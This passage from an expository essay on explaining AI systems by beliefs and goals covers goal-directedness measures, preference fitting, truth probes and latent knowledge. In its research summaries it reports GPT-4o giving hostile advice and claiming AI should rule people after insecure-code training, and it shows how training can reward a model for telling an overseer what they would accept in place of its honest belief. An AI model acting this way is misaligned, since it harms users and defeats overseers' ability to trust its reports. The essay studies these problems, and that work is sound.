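When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. Even an inefficient route was evidence for a goal, because a device that cannot detect anything beyond the next cell would rarely reach a distant balloon.

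These results depend on which hypotheses were compared. The only goals in the test were the four balloons, so it did not consider whether the triangle that turned at walls wanted to avoid them. The devices were also limited, since none could respond to a balloon across the maze. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. An agent with a fixed goal scored 92.1, worse than the device's 64.5. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to change its goal, its score improved to 30.3. Each change of goal lowers the probability of the agent hypothesis, which stops us from explaining just any behaviour by a long series of new goals.

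### Goals against chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a goal by how much better it predicts actions than chance does. They start with a utility function *U*, which gives a number to each outcome according to how good it is for the system. They then model a system that tends to choose better outcomes but may make mistakes. For a single choice, the probability of action *a* in situation *s* is:

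*p*_β(*a* | *s*) = exp(β*U*(*a*, *s*)) / Σ exp(β*U*(*a*′, *s*))

Here *U*(*a*, *s*) is the utility we should expect from the action, and the sum runs over all available actions. If β is 0, the model chooses at random, and if β is large, it nearly always takes the best action. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, uses whichever β fits the behaviour best. With *n* options, it is:

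MEG = max over β of the average of [ln *p*_β(*a* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*)]

For a series of choices, we add up the terms. The paper's example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting model also gives that choice a probability of 0.8, and the score is 0.19. If it always goes towards the cheese, the score is 0.69, the highest possible for a choice between two options. In bits, the scores are 0.28 and 1. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative and its behaviour is equally easy to predict.

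Reaching a harder goal gives stronger evidence that a system is pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a small grid where the system had to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the area, a perfect player's score fell, because a player that was not pursuing the goal would also reach a large area fairly often. For the same reason, beating a beginner is weaker evidence that a chess program aims to win than beating a master.

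The score is zero if the system's actions make no difference to the supposed goal. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) give the example of a mouse that will end up in a black hole whichever way it goes, so anything it does is the best way to get there. By the formula, all its actions have the same utility, so *p*_β is the same as chance and the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that whether the mouse's choices affect its utility can depend on how we model the situation.

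Chance is too weak a baseline for the dispute about algorithmic explanation, because a high score shows that a goal is useful for prediction but not that it is more useful than an algorithm. The smoke alarm would get the highest possible score for the goal of ringing when there is smoke and no alarm yet, and staying silent otherwise, but the four rows of its table predict its behaviour just as well. MacDermott and colleagues also point out that any system with fixed responses gets a perfect score if its goal can be to produce exactly the outputs it does produce, so they leave the system's own actions out of the goals they consider.

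### A target that moves

Suppose a system chooses between left and right ten times. A target is on the right, and the system goes right every time. One model ascribes to the system the goal of reaching the target, and gives each step towards it a probability of 0.9. Another model is the rule "go right", with a 1% chance of error. The goal model gains log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits over chance, on each choice, for a total of 8.5 bits. The rule gains 9.9 bits in total, so ascribing a goal has added nothing so far.

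Now the target moves to the left, and the system goes left ten times. The goal model gains another 8.5 bits. The rule gave each of these choices a probability of 0.01, so it loses log₂(0.5/0.01), or 5.6 bits, per choice, which is about 56 bits in total.

| Model | First ten choices | Next ten | All twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants to reach the target | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.0 |
| Go right | 9.9 | −56.4 | −46.6 |
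| Repeat the last move | 8.9 | 3.2 | 12.1 |
| Go towards the target | 9.9 | 9.9 | 19.7 |

Small differences in the totals are due to rounding. The rule "go right" loses so much partly because it gives errors such a low probability. With a 10% chance of error, it would have lost 23.2 bits in the second half. "Repeat the last move" does better because it is wrong only once, when the target moves. Its first prediction is at chance because there is no earlier move to repeat.

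The rule "go towards the target", again with 1% error, beats the goal model by nearly 3 bits, but only because we gave it a smaller chance of error. With the same chance of error, the two models would make the same predictions.

This rule still meets the definition of a purely algorithmic description. It mentions the target, but only as an object in the surroundings. We could restate it as "when light from the target falls on the left half of the sensor, go left", which connects an input with an output without specifying what any internal state stands for. Moving the target therefore shows that "go right" was a bad algorithmic description, not that we need to mention a goal.

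We can distinguish the goal from the rule by putting a barrier on the right, so that the only way to reach a target on that side is to start by going left. A system that has the goal of reaching the target should then go left, but the rule predicts right. If the system goes left ten times, the rule loses another 56.4 bits. However, we can replace the rule with "take the first step of the shortest open route to the target". This is a common kind of search procedure, and it is algorithmic too.

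Orseau and colleagues describe the general form of this reply. If we count every possible program as a device, one of those devices is a program that takes a goal and a description of the environment and works out the best action. We can then describe any agent as a device, and the description grows only by the length of that program, which stays the same however long we watch. The evidence can therefore favour the agent description by at most this fixed number of bits. Its advantage can be large only if we exclude some programs or penalize them, for example for taking a long time to run.

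The program that wins in this way still stores the goal separately. If we enter a different target there, the program will pursue that one instead. By Chalmers's generous standard, this seems to be enough for the program to have a goal in the generalized sense, even if we call that goal "parameter 3".

The same method can measure the gain from ascribing a belief. Suppose the target moves left, but a faulty sensor still shows it on the right, and the system goes right ten more times. The goal model loses 23.2 bits if it uses the target's true position. If we add that the system believes the target is on the right, the model gains 8.5 bits, an improvement of 31.7 bits. A rule that uses the sensor's reading does equally well. A goal or belief inferred this way may not correspond to any single state inside the system, and the same is true of the world model that Richens and colleagues extract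 from a capable agent's choices.

### Ability, distraction and rival goals

A system may fail to reach a goal because it doesn't pursue it or because it isn't able to. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's result with what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result given its abilities − random result)

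For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. Random towers average 15 cm. The model measures blocks well enough to reach 17 cm, but its tower is only 16.5 cm tall. It has gained 1.5 cm over random out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 0.75. The researchers estimated the best result a model could reach by testing each ability separately, such as measuring one block, and combining the results in simulations.

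They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025, and most did not fully use their abilities. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. Someone who predicted the models' behaviour from the goal and their abilities would have expected better towers than the models built. Newer models may score differently.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues ran an experiment much like the one with the moving target. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to find its way to a goal square on grids that varied in size and number of walls. They then reflected or rotated the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected its performance. A model with a fixed habit, such as going right,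 should have done worse on some of the changed grids.

The researchers also added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key about two-thirds of the time. The goal of reaching the square predicts most of what the model did, but not its moves towards useless keys. We could explain these by adding a second goal, of collecting keys, or by saying that the word "key" in the model's instructions makes moves towards the key more likely, but the results don't favour either description.

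Arghal and colleagues used probes to read a rough map of the grid from the model's activations, including the positions of the model and the goal. The map was often imprecise, but the model's actions were broadly consistent with it. This is a better reason to ascribe beliefs than behaviour alone, because it connects some of the model's choices to its internal states. It also depends on representations, whereas the two formal measures use only inputs and outputs.

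Even when a goal predicts well, slightly different goals may predict equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. In the twenty choices above, the system might want to reach the target, to reach the brightest object, or to reach the target within a minute. To choose between these, we would have to make the target dimmer or move it further away, and there would always be more variations of the goal to rule out. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because a score only shows how well a formal model fits a system. But it is an objective fact that one model on a given list fits better than another. We just can't tell from the scores whether the list includes the right one.

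*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) accepts this from the start, and treats it as normal that one system can be interpreted as an agent in many ways. Dennett had gone further, imagining two people who interpret a woman called Ella differently and predict her behaviour equally well over the years, but disagree about whether she will kill herself. He thought there might be no deeper fact about which of them had described her real beliefs, even after one prediction came true. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still treats it as an open problem to define goals and beliefs precisely enough to measure them in an AI system.

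### Utilities fitted to a model's choices

In the experiments described so far, researchers already knew or guessed the goal. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead tried to infer language models' values from their choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as being given a pet parrot, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

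They then gave each event an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is:

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²))

Φ converts the difference into a probability. If the mean utility of *x* is 1 higher and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. A good fit would count as a real pattern by Dennett's standard, because the utilities would use 1,000 numbers to describe the choices between all 124,750 pairs of 500 events.

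The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. If the choices were random, a quarter would. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the values were disturbing. For example, the researchers calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

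A later paper, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), repeated the fitting procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

These figures show that one ranking accounts for most of a model's answers, but a ranking need not come from a desire. A program that counted the pleasant words in each description and chose the description with more would never produce a cycle, apart from ties, and its utilities would predict its choices on new pairs very well. Like MEG, the accuracy measures the advantage over chance, not over an algorithm like this one. Mazeika and colleagues found that probes could predict the utilities from the models' activations, but that doesn't show that the models use the ranking when they act.

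### Do the preferences stay the same?

We learn more if we change how we ask the questions when we test the utilities. Testing them on new pairs from the same questionnaire is like watching the system only while the target stays on the right.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 survey questions about values, varying only the order of the answer options and whether a model had to reply with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between the people of different countries. They also repeated part of the study by Mazeika and colleagues, but allowed the models to express indifference, and the main findings no longer held. When a model has to choose, a slight habit unrelated to values can look like a preference. Presenting each pair in both orders cancels out the effect of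 a habit of answering "A", but not of a habit of choosing, say, the more familiar country.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models rank countries differently depending on the deployment setting. The models may still have preferences, since people also choose differently at work and at home. But if we need a new set of utilities for every setting, the description gets longer and the pattern becomes weaker.

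What models say they prefer can also differ from what they do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between the fitted utilities and the models' behaviour, despite the utilities' high accuracy on new pairs. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred models' preferences from their choices between actions with uncertain outcomes. These inferred preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. This suggests that some preferences help to predict behaviour, but that a questionnaire is a poor way to find them.

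### Learning to write bad code

Researchers can also train a model and see which description of the training predicts the result. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on otherwise harmless examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending something dangerous or claiming that AI should rule over people. The same code did not have this broad effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

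The description "it now writes insecure code", like the rule "go right", fits the training examples but doesn't predict behaviour elsewhere. "It now behaves like someone who wants to harm the user" accounts for both the code and the dangerous advice. It also explains why the security class mattered, because a helpful person might write insecure code for a teacher who asked for it.

Suppose that 20 of a model's 100 answers on subjects other than code are hostile. If we expected the training to affect only code, and gave each answer a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hostile, it would take about 199 bits to record which answers were hostile. If we expected a hostile character to appear in one answer in five, it would take about 72 bits. But we could save as many bits by assuming that one answer in five is hostile, without ascribing a character to the model. Ascribing a character helps only if it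 lets us predict something new, for example that a model that has started to give bad medical advice will also give bad financial advice.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI later looked for the cause inside the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they compared GPT-4o's activations before and after such training, using features like those in circuit tracing. Several features that had become more active seemed to correspond to kinds of character. The most important, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, was active on text by or about morally dubious people. Strengthening it made the original model give hostile answers more often, and weakening it made the retrained model give them less often.

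A character trait such as spite describes how someone tends to behave, but not what they want on a particular occasion or how they think they can get it. To show that the model wants to harm a user, researchers would have to find that it chooses different means as the situation changes. For example, it should stop recommending a dangerous drug if it learns that the drug would cure this user. If it keeps recommending the drug, it is probably imitating the way a spiteful character talks.

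The persona features are also a finding about the mechanism. A strictly algorithmic account could be that training on insecure code increases the activation of a particular feature, which makes a certain range of outputs more likely on many subjects. This covers the same broad change in behaviour as a description in terms of character. Wang and colleagues found the feature by comparing activations, but they learned that it had to do with character by reading the texts that activate it.

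## How reliable are explanations by belief and goal?

An explanation by belief and goal has the virtues Chalmers claims for it only if the system has those beliefs and goals. If it doesn't, the explanation may be easy to understand but wrong, its reasons won't be the system's, and generalizations from it may fail in new cases. People check their explanations of one another partly by asking. Asking is a weak check on AI systems because the reasons a model writes down often don't reflect how it produced its behaviour, so researchers need another way to find out what a system believes and wants.

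### Interpreting Karl

The American philosopher David Lewis described the problem in 1974 with an imaginary man called Karl. We know everything about Karl as a physical system but nothing about his mind, and we have to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Davidson had named this task "radical interpretation" the year before, but he allowed the interpreter to use only behaviour. Chalmers adapts Lewis's version to AI by having the interpreter start from the algorithmic facts and any relevant facts about the environment. Lewis admitted that nobody could know so much about a real brain, but we can know nearly that much about a neural network.

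A thought-logging program would carry out this interpretation continuously, using the algorithmic facts to produce a list of attitudes. Lewis had already suggested a form for the entries: Karl believes or desires, to a certain degree and at a certain time, what a certain sentence expresses.

A complete log of a system's attitudes might be infinite, because a system that believes Qf8 will win arguably also believes that Qf8 will win or it is raining in Perth, and so on. One remedy is to log only currently active attitudes, which a network would encode in its activations. Standing beliefs, such as one about the capital of France, would be in the weights. Chalmers also allows that a system may have attitudes to propositions that no human sentence expresses, and he would invent new notation for them. Such entries might be accurate, but ordinary users would find them hardly easier to understand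 than an algorithm.

### Two logs for one program

Willard Van Orman Quine, another American philosopher, argued in 1960 that the evidence may never settle what someone means. In his best-known example, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean *rabbit*, but it might also mean a stage in a rabbit's life, or a part of a rabbit still attached to it. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at these. Quine thought that two translations of a whole language could conflict and both still fit everything its speakers do. Davidson extended the problem to belief. What people say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe, so an interpreter who changes their interpretation of one can often compensate by changing their interpretation of the other.

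Beliefs and desires can compensate for each other in the same way. Suppose the chess program can play Qf8, which either wins or loses, or a safe move that draws. One interpreter attributes to the program a credence of 0.8 that Qf8 wins, and values of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Another attributes a credence of only 0.5, but thinks the program cares four times as much about the result in cases where Qf8 is a winning move, so she multiplies the values by 1.6 in those cases and by 0.4 in the others.

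| Move | Expected value with credence 0.8 | Expected value with credence 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qf8 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 | 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.8 |
| Safe move | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 |

The totals agree for any other move too, so we can't tell from the program's choice which interpreter is right. Most of us would reject the second interpretation because it is odd to value a draw more when Qf8 would have won. But that relies on an assumption about what is reasonable to want, which we didn't learn from the program.

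*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, raises an old problem for thought logging, the practice of recording a system's beliefs and desires over time. If several incompatible sets of attitudes fit a system equally well, there may be no unique sequence to record, and the log will partly reflect its designer's choices. The abstract concludes that we must either find constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation or give up interpretivism, the view that a system has whatever attitudes make the best sense of its behaviour.

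Indeterminacy did not trouble Davidson, who compared it to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, where different numbers record the same facts. This is a good answer if people use a log only to predict the program's choices. But an engineer who reads "0.8" will probably take it to show how far she can trust the move, and she might decide differently if she read "0.5".

Looking inside the program can help. If one of its activations is near 0.8 for moves that win about 80% of the time, and a later step multiplies this number by the value of winning, the first interpretation is better. The abstract's argument is therefore strongest against a log based on behaviour alone. But internal evidence needs interpreting too, as the tiny XOR network with its thousands of rival algorithms showed. It can rule out some logs, but more than one may remain.

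### What a state is about

The usual guides to what a state stands for are the information it carries and how the system uses it, but neither is enough alone. Millière and Buckner describe a state in a frog's brain that becomes active when a fly passes, and sometimes when a bee does. If the state stands for whatever causes it, it stands for "fly or bee" and is never wrong. The state's history avoids this problem if evolution selected the state to detect flies, because the state then stands for "fly" and is wrong when a bee activates it.

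A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet raises the same question. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders, networks that copy a model's activations through a wide middle layer in which few units are active at a time. The largest had 34 million units, with only about a hundred active at once. One unit responded to texts and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. Both the information the unit carries and the way the model uses it suggest that it stands for the bridge. But Chalmers points out that other bridges can activate it too. We could say that the model mistakes them for the Golden Gate Bridge, or that the feature stands for something broader, and the two interpretations would lead to different entries in a log.

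According to Chalmers, the information a state carries is a good guide to what it represents in perception, but a weaker one for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. How the system uses the state is a better guide for those concepts, but often leaves several interpretations open. His main principle of use is that, roughly, a system desires an outcome if its actions would bring that outcome about were its beliefs true. Because this defines desires in terms of beliefs, an interpreter can still adjust one to fit the other, as with the two chess logs.

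Language models raise a further difficulty, because training a model to predict the next word might give its states only the function of tracking words, not things in the world. Millière and Buckner cite a reply from Mollo and Millière, who argue that later training on human ratings rewards factual accuracy, and so can select states for what they indicate about the world. If so, the content of a model's states depends partly on how developers trained it, and a researcher might not be able to work it out from the finished weights and activations alone.

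### Looking for beliefs about what is true

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards in 2024 for deciding whether an internal state of a language model counts as a belief.

| Standard | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state tracks what is true | It is as active for "Rome is in Spain" as for "Rome is in Italy" |
| Coherence | The states are consistent with one another | It is active for a sentence and for its negation |
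| Uniformity | One method of reading the state works for every subject | A probe that works on cities fails on animals |
| Use | The system relies on the state in producing its output | Changing the state doesn't change any answer |

Researchers have mostly tested these standards with truth probes. They give a model many true and false sentences, record the activations, and train a probe to distinguish the true sentences from the false ones. Azaria and Mitchell reported success in 2023 with probes trained on affirmative sentences. But when Levinstein and Herrmann tested such probes on negations of the training sentences, the probes did worse than chance.

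A probe that had learned nothing useful would score about 50%, so a lower score needs an explanation. If a probe is 90% accurate on affirmative sentences but ignores the word "not", it will classify "Rome is not in Italy" as true, just as it does "Rome is in Italy", and will get only 10% of the negations right. Levinstein and Herrmann suspected that the probes had learned something that often correlates with truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

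Later work partly repaired this failure. As Friedman and Duede report, Marks and Tegmark (2024) found a clear linear distinction between true and false statements in large enough models, and could make a model treat a true statement as false by changing its activations. Bürger and colleagues then found two relevant directions in the activations. One separates true from false sentences of either kind, and the other reverses when a sentence contains a negation. In a simplified example, suppose that a probe trained only on affirmative sentences adds up the readings along both directions:

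| Sentence | General direction | Direction that reverses | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| False, affirmative | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| True, negated | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| False, negated | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The sum has the right sign for both affirmative sentences and the wrong sign for both negated ones. A probe trained on all four kinds could learn to use only the general direction and get every sentence right. This helps with accuracy and uniformity. Goldstein and Levinstein consider it unsettled in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* whether models use an internal distinction between true and false when they decide what to write.

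A successful truth probe might be detecting something other than truth. Friedman and Duede suggest "widely believed by experts" as an alternative, because experts believe most of the true sentences in a typical test and few of the false ones. Researchers could tell the two apart only by testing the probe on sentences they know the experts are wrong about.

### How sure is the model?

The chess log contained a credence of 0.8, but researchers have no agreed way to measure a language model's credences. Millière and Buckner report that Keeling and Street (2025) doubt all three of the usual methods.

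The simplest way to measure how strongly a model believes something is to ask it how confident it is, but its reply depends partly on the random draw that produces the text. Another way is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. The result then depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours words with high scores. If "yes" scores 1 higher than "no" and these are the only options, the model answers "yes" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. A user can choose any of these settings without changing the network.

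The third method is to read the probabilities directly at a fixed temperature. But these are probabilities of words, while a credence concerns a proposition. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France, and starts its answer with "Paris" with probability 0.6 and with "The" with probability 0.3. Many answers that start with "The" will go on to say that the capital is Paris, so the model's credence is probably not 0.6. We could add up the probabilities of all the sentences that mean the same thing, but we would have to decide which ones do, and the total would still measure only how likely the model is to *write* that Paris is the capital.

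### Believing and accepting

Philosophers distinguish believing a claim from accepting it, or treating it as true for some practical purpose. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares his defence, without believing it. Beliefs change with the evidence and stay much the same from one setting to another, whereas what we accept depends on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance in a model, because a state of mere acceptance could also affect the model's output, occur across many topics and be fairly consistent with its other states.

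One recommended test is to see how behaviour varies with the stakes and the evidence. Suppose a coding agent deletes a temporary file on the assumption that a backup exists, but checks the backup before deleting a customer database. This might suggest that the agent only accepts that the backup exists, rather than believing it. But the agent could also believe it with a credence of 0.95. If checking is a loss of 1 unit and losing the temporary file is a loss of 10, the expected loss from not checking is 0.5, so the agent should skip the check. If losing the database is a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 50, so it should check. Changing the stakes is therefore not enough to show whether the agent believes that the backup exists or only accepts it.

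Changing the evidence would help distinguish an agent that believes there is a backup from one that assumes so only because the user told it to. After reading that last night's backup failed, the first agent should change everything it does that depends on the backup, while the second might continue as before. Researchers could also train a probe on activations from these cases to tell them apart, so Friedman and Duede have shown that existing probes are limited, but not that no probe could do better. They admit that designing suitable data would be a research project in itself.

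More broadly, they propose studying behaviour in many settings before looking for its mechanism. They borrow an example from neuroscience, in which researchers studied weakly electric fish by applying signals to the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, the researchers realized that signals from prey reach only a small part of the body. When they used similarly narrow signals in the laboratory, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed. Similarly, researchers who test a language model only on short true and false sentences may not activate the mechanisms it uses when it works as an agent.

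Evidence about intentions is harder to interpret than evidence about beliefs. Friedman and Duede discuss work by Williams on a model that writes rhyming couplets. When the model seemed to have settled on "hat" as the last word, the alternative "cat" still influenced how it completed the line. Williams thought an intention should involve more commitment. Friedman and Duede reply that people also carry out plans in ways that keep another option open, so the same internal evidence fits both a weak commitment and a sensible plan with a fallback.

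### Putting activations into words

Researchers have to train a separate probe for each proposition, which makes probes unsuitable for an open-ended log. In December 2025, Karvonen and colleagues presented a more flexible tool, the activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer ordinary English questions about a system's activations. Its answers are sentences, so it could in principle fill a log with propositions nobody had thought of in advance.

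Checking the answers is especially important because they are easy to understand. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing methods of this general kind on models with hidden knowledge. For example, developers could train a model to know a secret word but never say it, then see whether the oracle finds the word.

The secret must be hard to guess because the oracle is itself a language model and can guess from general knowledge. If the activations show only that the text is about chess, the oracle might answer that the system wants to win, because most chess players do. A better test would include a system trained to lose. Even if the oracle finds the secret word, researchers would still have to check, as with any probe, whether the system uses that information.

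### Honest answers and acceptable answers

Friedl and colleagues also ask whether developers could train a system to report its own beliefs. Such training is most valuable, and most difficult, when the system knows things the developers can't observe.

They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the system's own best guess. Suppose a system receives reports on temperature, rain and wind, and on that basis gives sunshine a probability of 0.7. The honest answer is then "sunny", even if the day is in fact cloudy. In general, an answer *y* to a question about *Y* is honest if, for every other possible answer *y*′:

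*P*(*Y* = *y* | observations) ≥ *P*(*Y* = *y*′ | observations)

*P* is the probability according to the system's own model of the world, not according to the developers.

Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and developers reward a system for giving the same labels. Even if every label is right, the system could earn full reward in two ways. It could report whether it thinks the code is correct, or it could predict what the engineer would think. The difference appears only later, when the code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to find. The honest system reports the fault, while the system that predicts the engineer calls the code correct.

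Friedl and colleagues prove that if an honest system and one that predicts the engineer perform equally well, and training favours neither, training may produce the one that predicts the engineer. If the engineer makes mistakes during training in a pattern the system can learn, every fully capable system will predict the engineer, because an honest system would score lower whenever the engineer was wrong.

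The proof assumes that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, that each question clearly refers to one of them, and that the system is never mistaken about what it observes. These assumptions make honesty easier, so dropping them would probably not help. If a system's concepts were very different from ours, it might have no honest answer to some of our questions. The proof also treats a capable system as one that does as well as possible in every condition, which no real system does.

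The assumption that training favours neither honest nor dishonest systems matters most. Real training might favour honest ones, perhaps because reporting a belief is simpler than modelling an engineer's mistakes, or it might favour dishonest ones. The theorem shows that a dishonest result is possible, but not how likely it is. It also covers only training that depends on behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to give feedback instead. But a similar problem may arise if we train an activation oracle only on questions whose answers people can check, because the oracle could learn to give the answers that people would accept.

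This example also shows a strength of explanation by goals. The two systems have identical records in training, and the easiest way to distinguish them is to say that one aims to report what is true and the other aims to match the engineer. These goals lead to different predictions for a class of difficult code. But we can't tell from the training record which goal a given system has, so the explanation depends on other evidence.

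### The same belief, computed differently

Even if we correctly ascribe a belief to a system, we may not be able to predict what it will do in a new situation. The network that adds modulo 113 first memorized the sums in its training data and later learned to add on a circle. If 100 + 20 was among those sums, the network would answer 7 at both stages, and by a generous standard it would believe each time that 100 + 20 is 7. But it would probably fail on a sum it had never seen at the early stage and succeed at the later one.

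Someone who defends explanation by belief could say that the later network also has a belief about how to add any two numbers. Teachers similarly distinguish a pupil who understands multiplication from one who has only learned the tables. But researchers would know to ascribe this belief only after testing the network on new sums or studying its algorithm. Knowing the algorithm would let them predict the difference before testing it.

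Another reply is that the network didn't have the same belief at both stages, because it used the relevant states differently. This removes the failed prediction. But if every difference in computation changes the content of a belief, chess programs of different designs can never share a belief about f8, and we lose the generalizations about their common mistakes. To keep those generalizations, we have to ignore some differences in how the programs work, and any of these may affect how a program plays in an unfamiliar position.

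Familiar generalizations about people may also fail for AI systems. Chalmers accepts that quite different psychological principles may apply to them, apart from some version of the principle that a system does what it believes will bring about what it desires. Someone who reads in a log that a model believes it made a mistake may expect it to be more careful tomorrow, as a person might be, but the model may not remember the conversation. The reader understands the log entry largely by knowing how people behave, and that knowledge can mislead them about the model.

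### Doubts about the words "belief" and "desire"

The philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland have long criticized belief and desire as crude categories from everyday psychology. Chalmers partly agrees, and expects researchers to replace these categories with more precise ones over time. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, argued in 2022 that we should not describe current language models as having beliefs or knowledge.

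A common reason to doubt explanations of language models by belief and goal is that developers train the models to predict words. Millière and Buckner think it is a fallacy to conclude that the models do nothing else, because the task that shaped a system doesn't fully describe what the system does. For example, natural selection favours animals that leave descendants, but an animal looking for water isn't only trying to reproduce.

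Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious objection. A small change in the wording of a question can change a model's answer, as it did with survey preferences in earlier experiments. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that the same model wants to win when it plays chess but not when it writes a poem. Or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, that leads to different answers in different conversations.

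Both replies weaken the explanations they are meant to defend. If every conversation creates a new agent, we can learn little about the next conversation from a log of this one. Almost any answer might please some user, so we can predict very little from the goal of pleasing the user until we specify what the model thinks this user would like.

Coding agents provide better evidence of goals, because they divide a task into steps, test the result and try something else when a step fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that users set these goals in their instructions, that many agents start each session without memory, and that several kinds of training and instruction influence an agent at once. They conclude that it is still an open question whether language models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

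Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend ascribing attitudes in another way. They start from the idea that a language model, like a library or a photocopier, passes on human writing without having beliefs or intentions. They show that this idea can explain some new sentences too. If a simple program replaces a name in a human sentence and produces "Plato was born in 1564", the result is new and false, but its meaning still comes from human writing. The idea has more difficulty with a model that invents a name for something new, such as part of a picture it has just drawn with text characters. Nobody had used the name for that thing before, so the model can't have copied the name's reference from human writing.

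An intention to name the part would explain why the system gave it a new label. Lederman and Mahowald argue that there is evidence of such intentions if interpretivism is true. They stress that interpretivism requires neither consciousness nor intelligence, and that very simple creatures could have beliefs and intentions. But anyone who thinks a belief also needs a suitable internal state will want further evidence. The case for an intention would also be weaker if a mechanism for linking new labels to objects explained the naming equally well.

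Chalmers answers doubts about machine minds by saying that generalized attitudes don't require a mind. This doesn't solve the problems of instability or indeterminacy, because a generalized belief that changes with the wording of the question is no better a guide to a model's behaviour than an ordinary belief that does the same. Chalmers would treat such cases like those of people who are somewhere between believing and not believing, and whose beliefs may depend on the context. That may be accurate, but the log would then have to specify the context for each entry.

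### Representations without attitudes

A more cautious approach is to say what a system's states represent without saying what it believes or wants. Goldstein and Levinstein's survey supports this approach for language models. They check the models against five conditions from philosophical theories of representation: the states carry information, affect behaviour, take part in familiar patterns of reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. They find good evidence that the models meet all five, but are undecided about whether the models have beliefs and desires.

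A researcher who takes this approach can say that a certain state represented Texas while a model answered one question, without claiming that the model has a stable belief about Texas. The narrower claim is easier to test, and it remains true even if the model handles a reworded question differently. But it is harder to extend to new cases. Attributing goals is most useful when a system meets an obstacle and has to find another way round, and we can't predict which way it will choose from a list of what its states represent.

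Representations alone also don't show whether a system believes something or is trying to bring it about. In a thermostat, the metal strip and the dial both represent temperatures. The strip moves with the room's temperature, while the dial stays where someone set it and the heating runs until the strip reaches the matching position. Chalmers gives the example of a system that represents members of some group as often being denied loans. To tell whether this is a belief or a goal, researchers could check whether the representation changes when the denial rate does, or stays fixed while later steps produce decisions that bring the rate closer to it.

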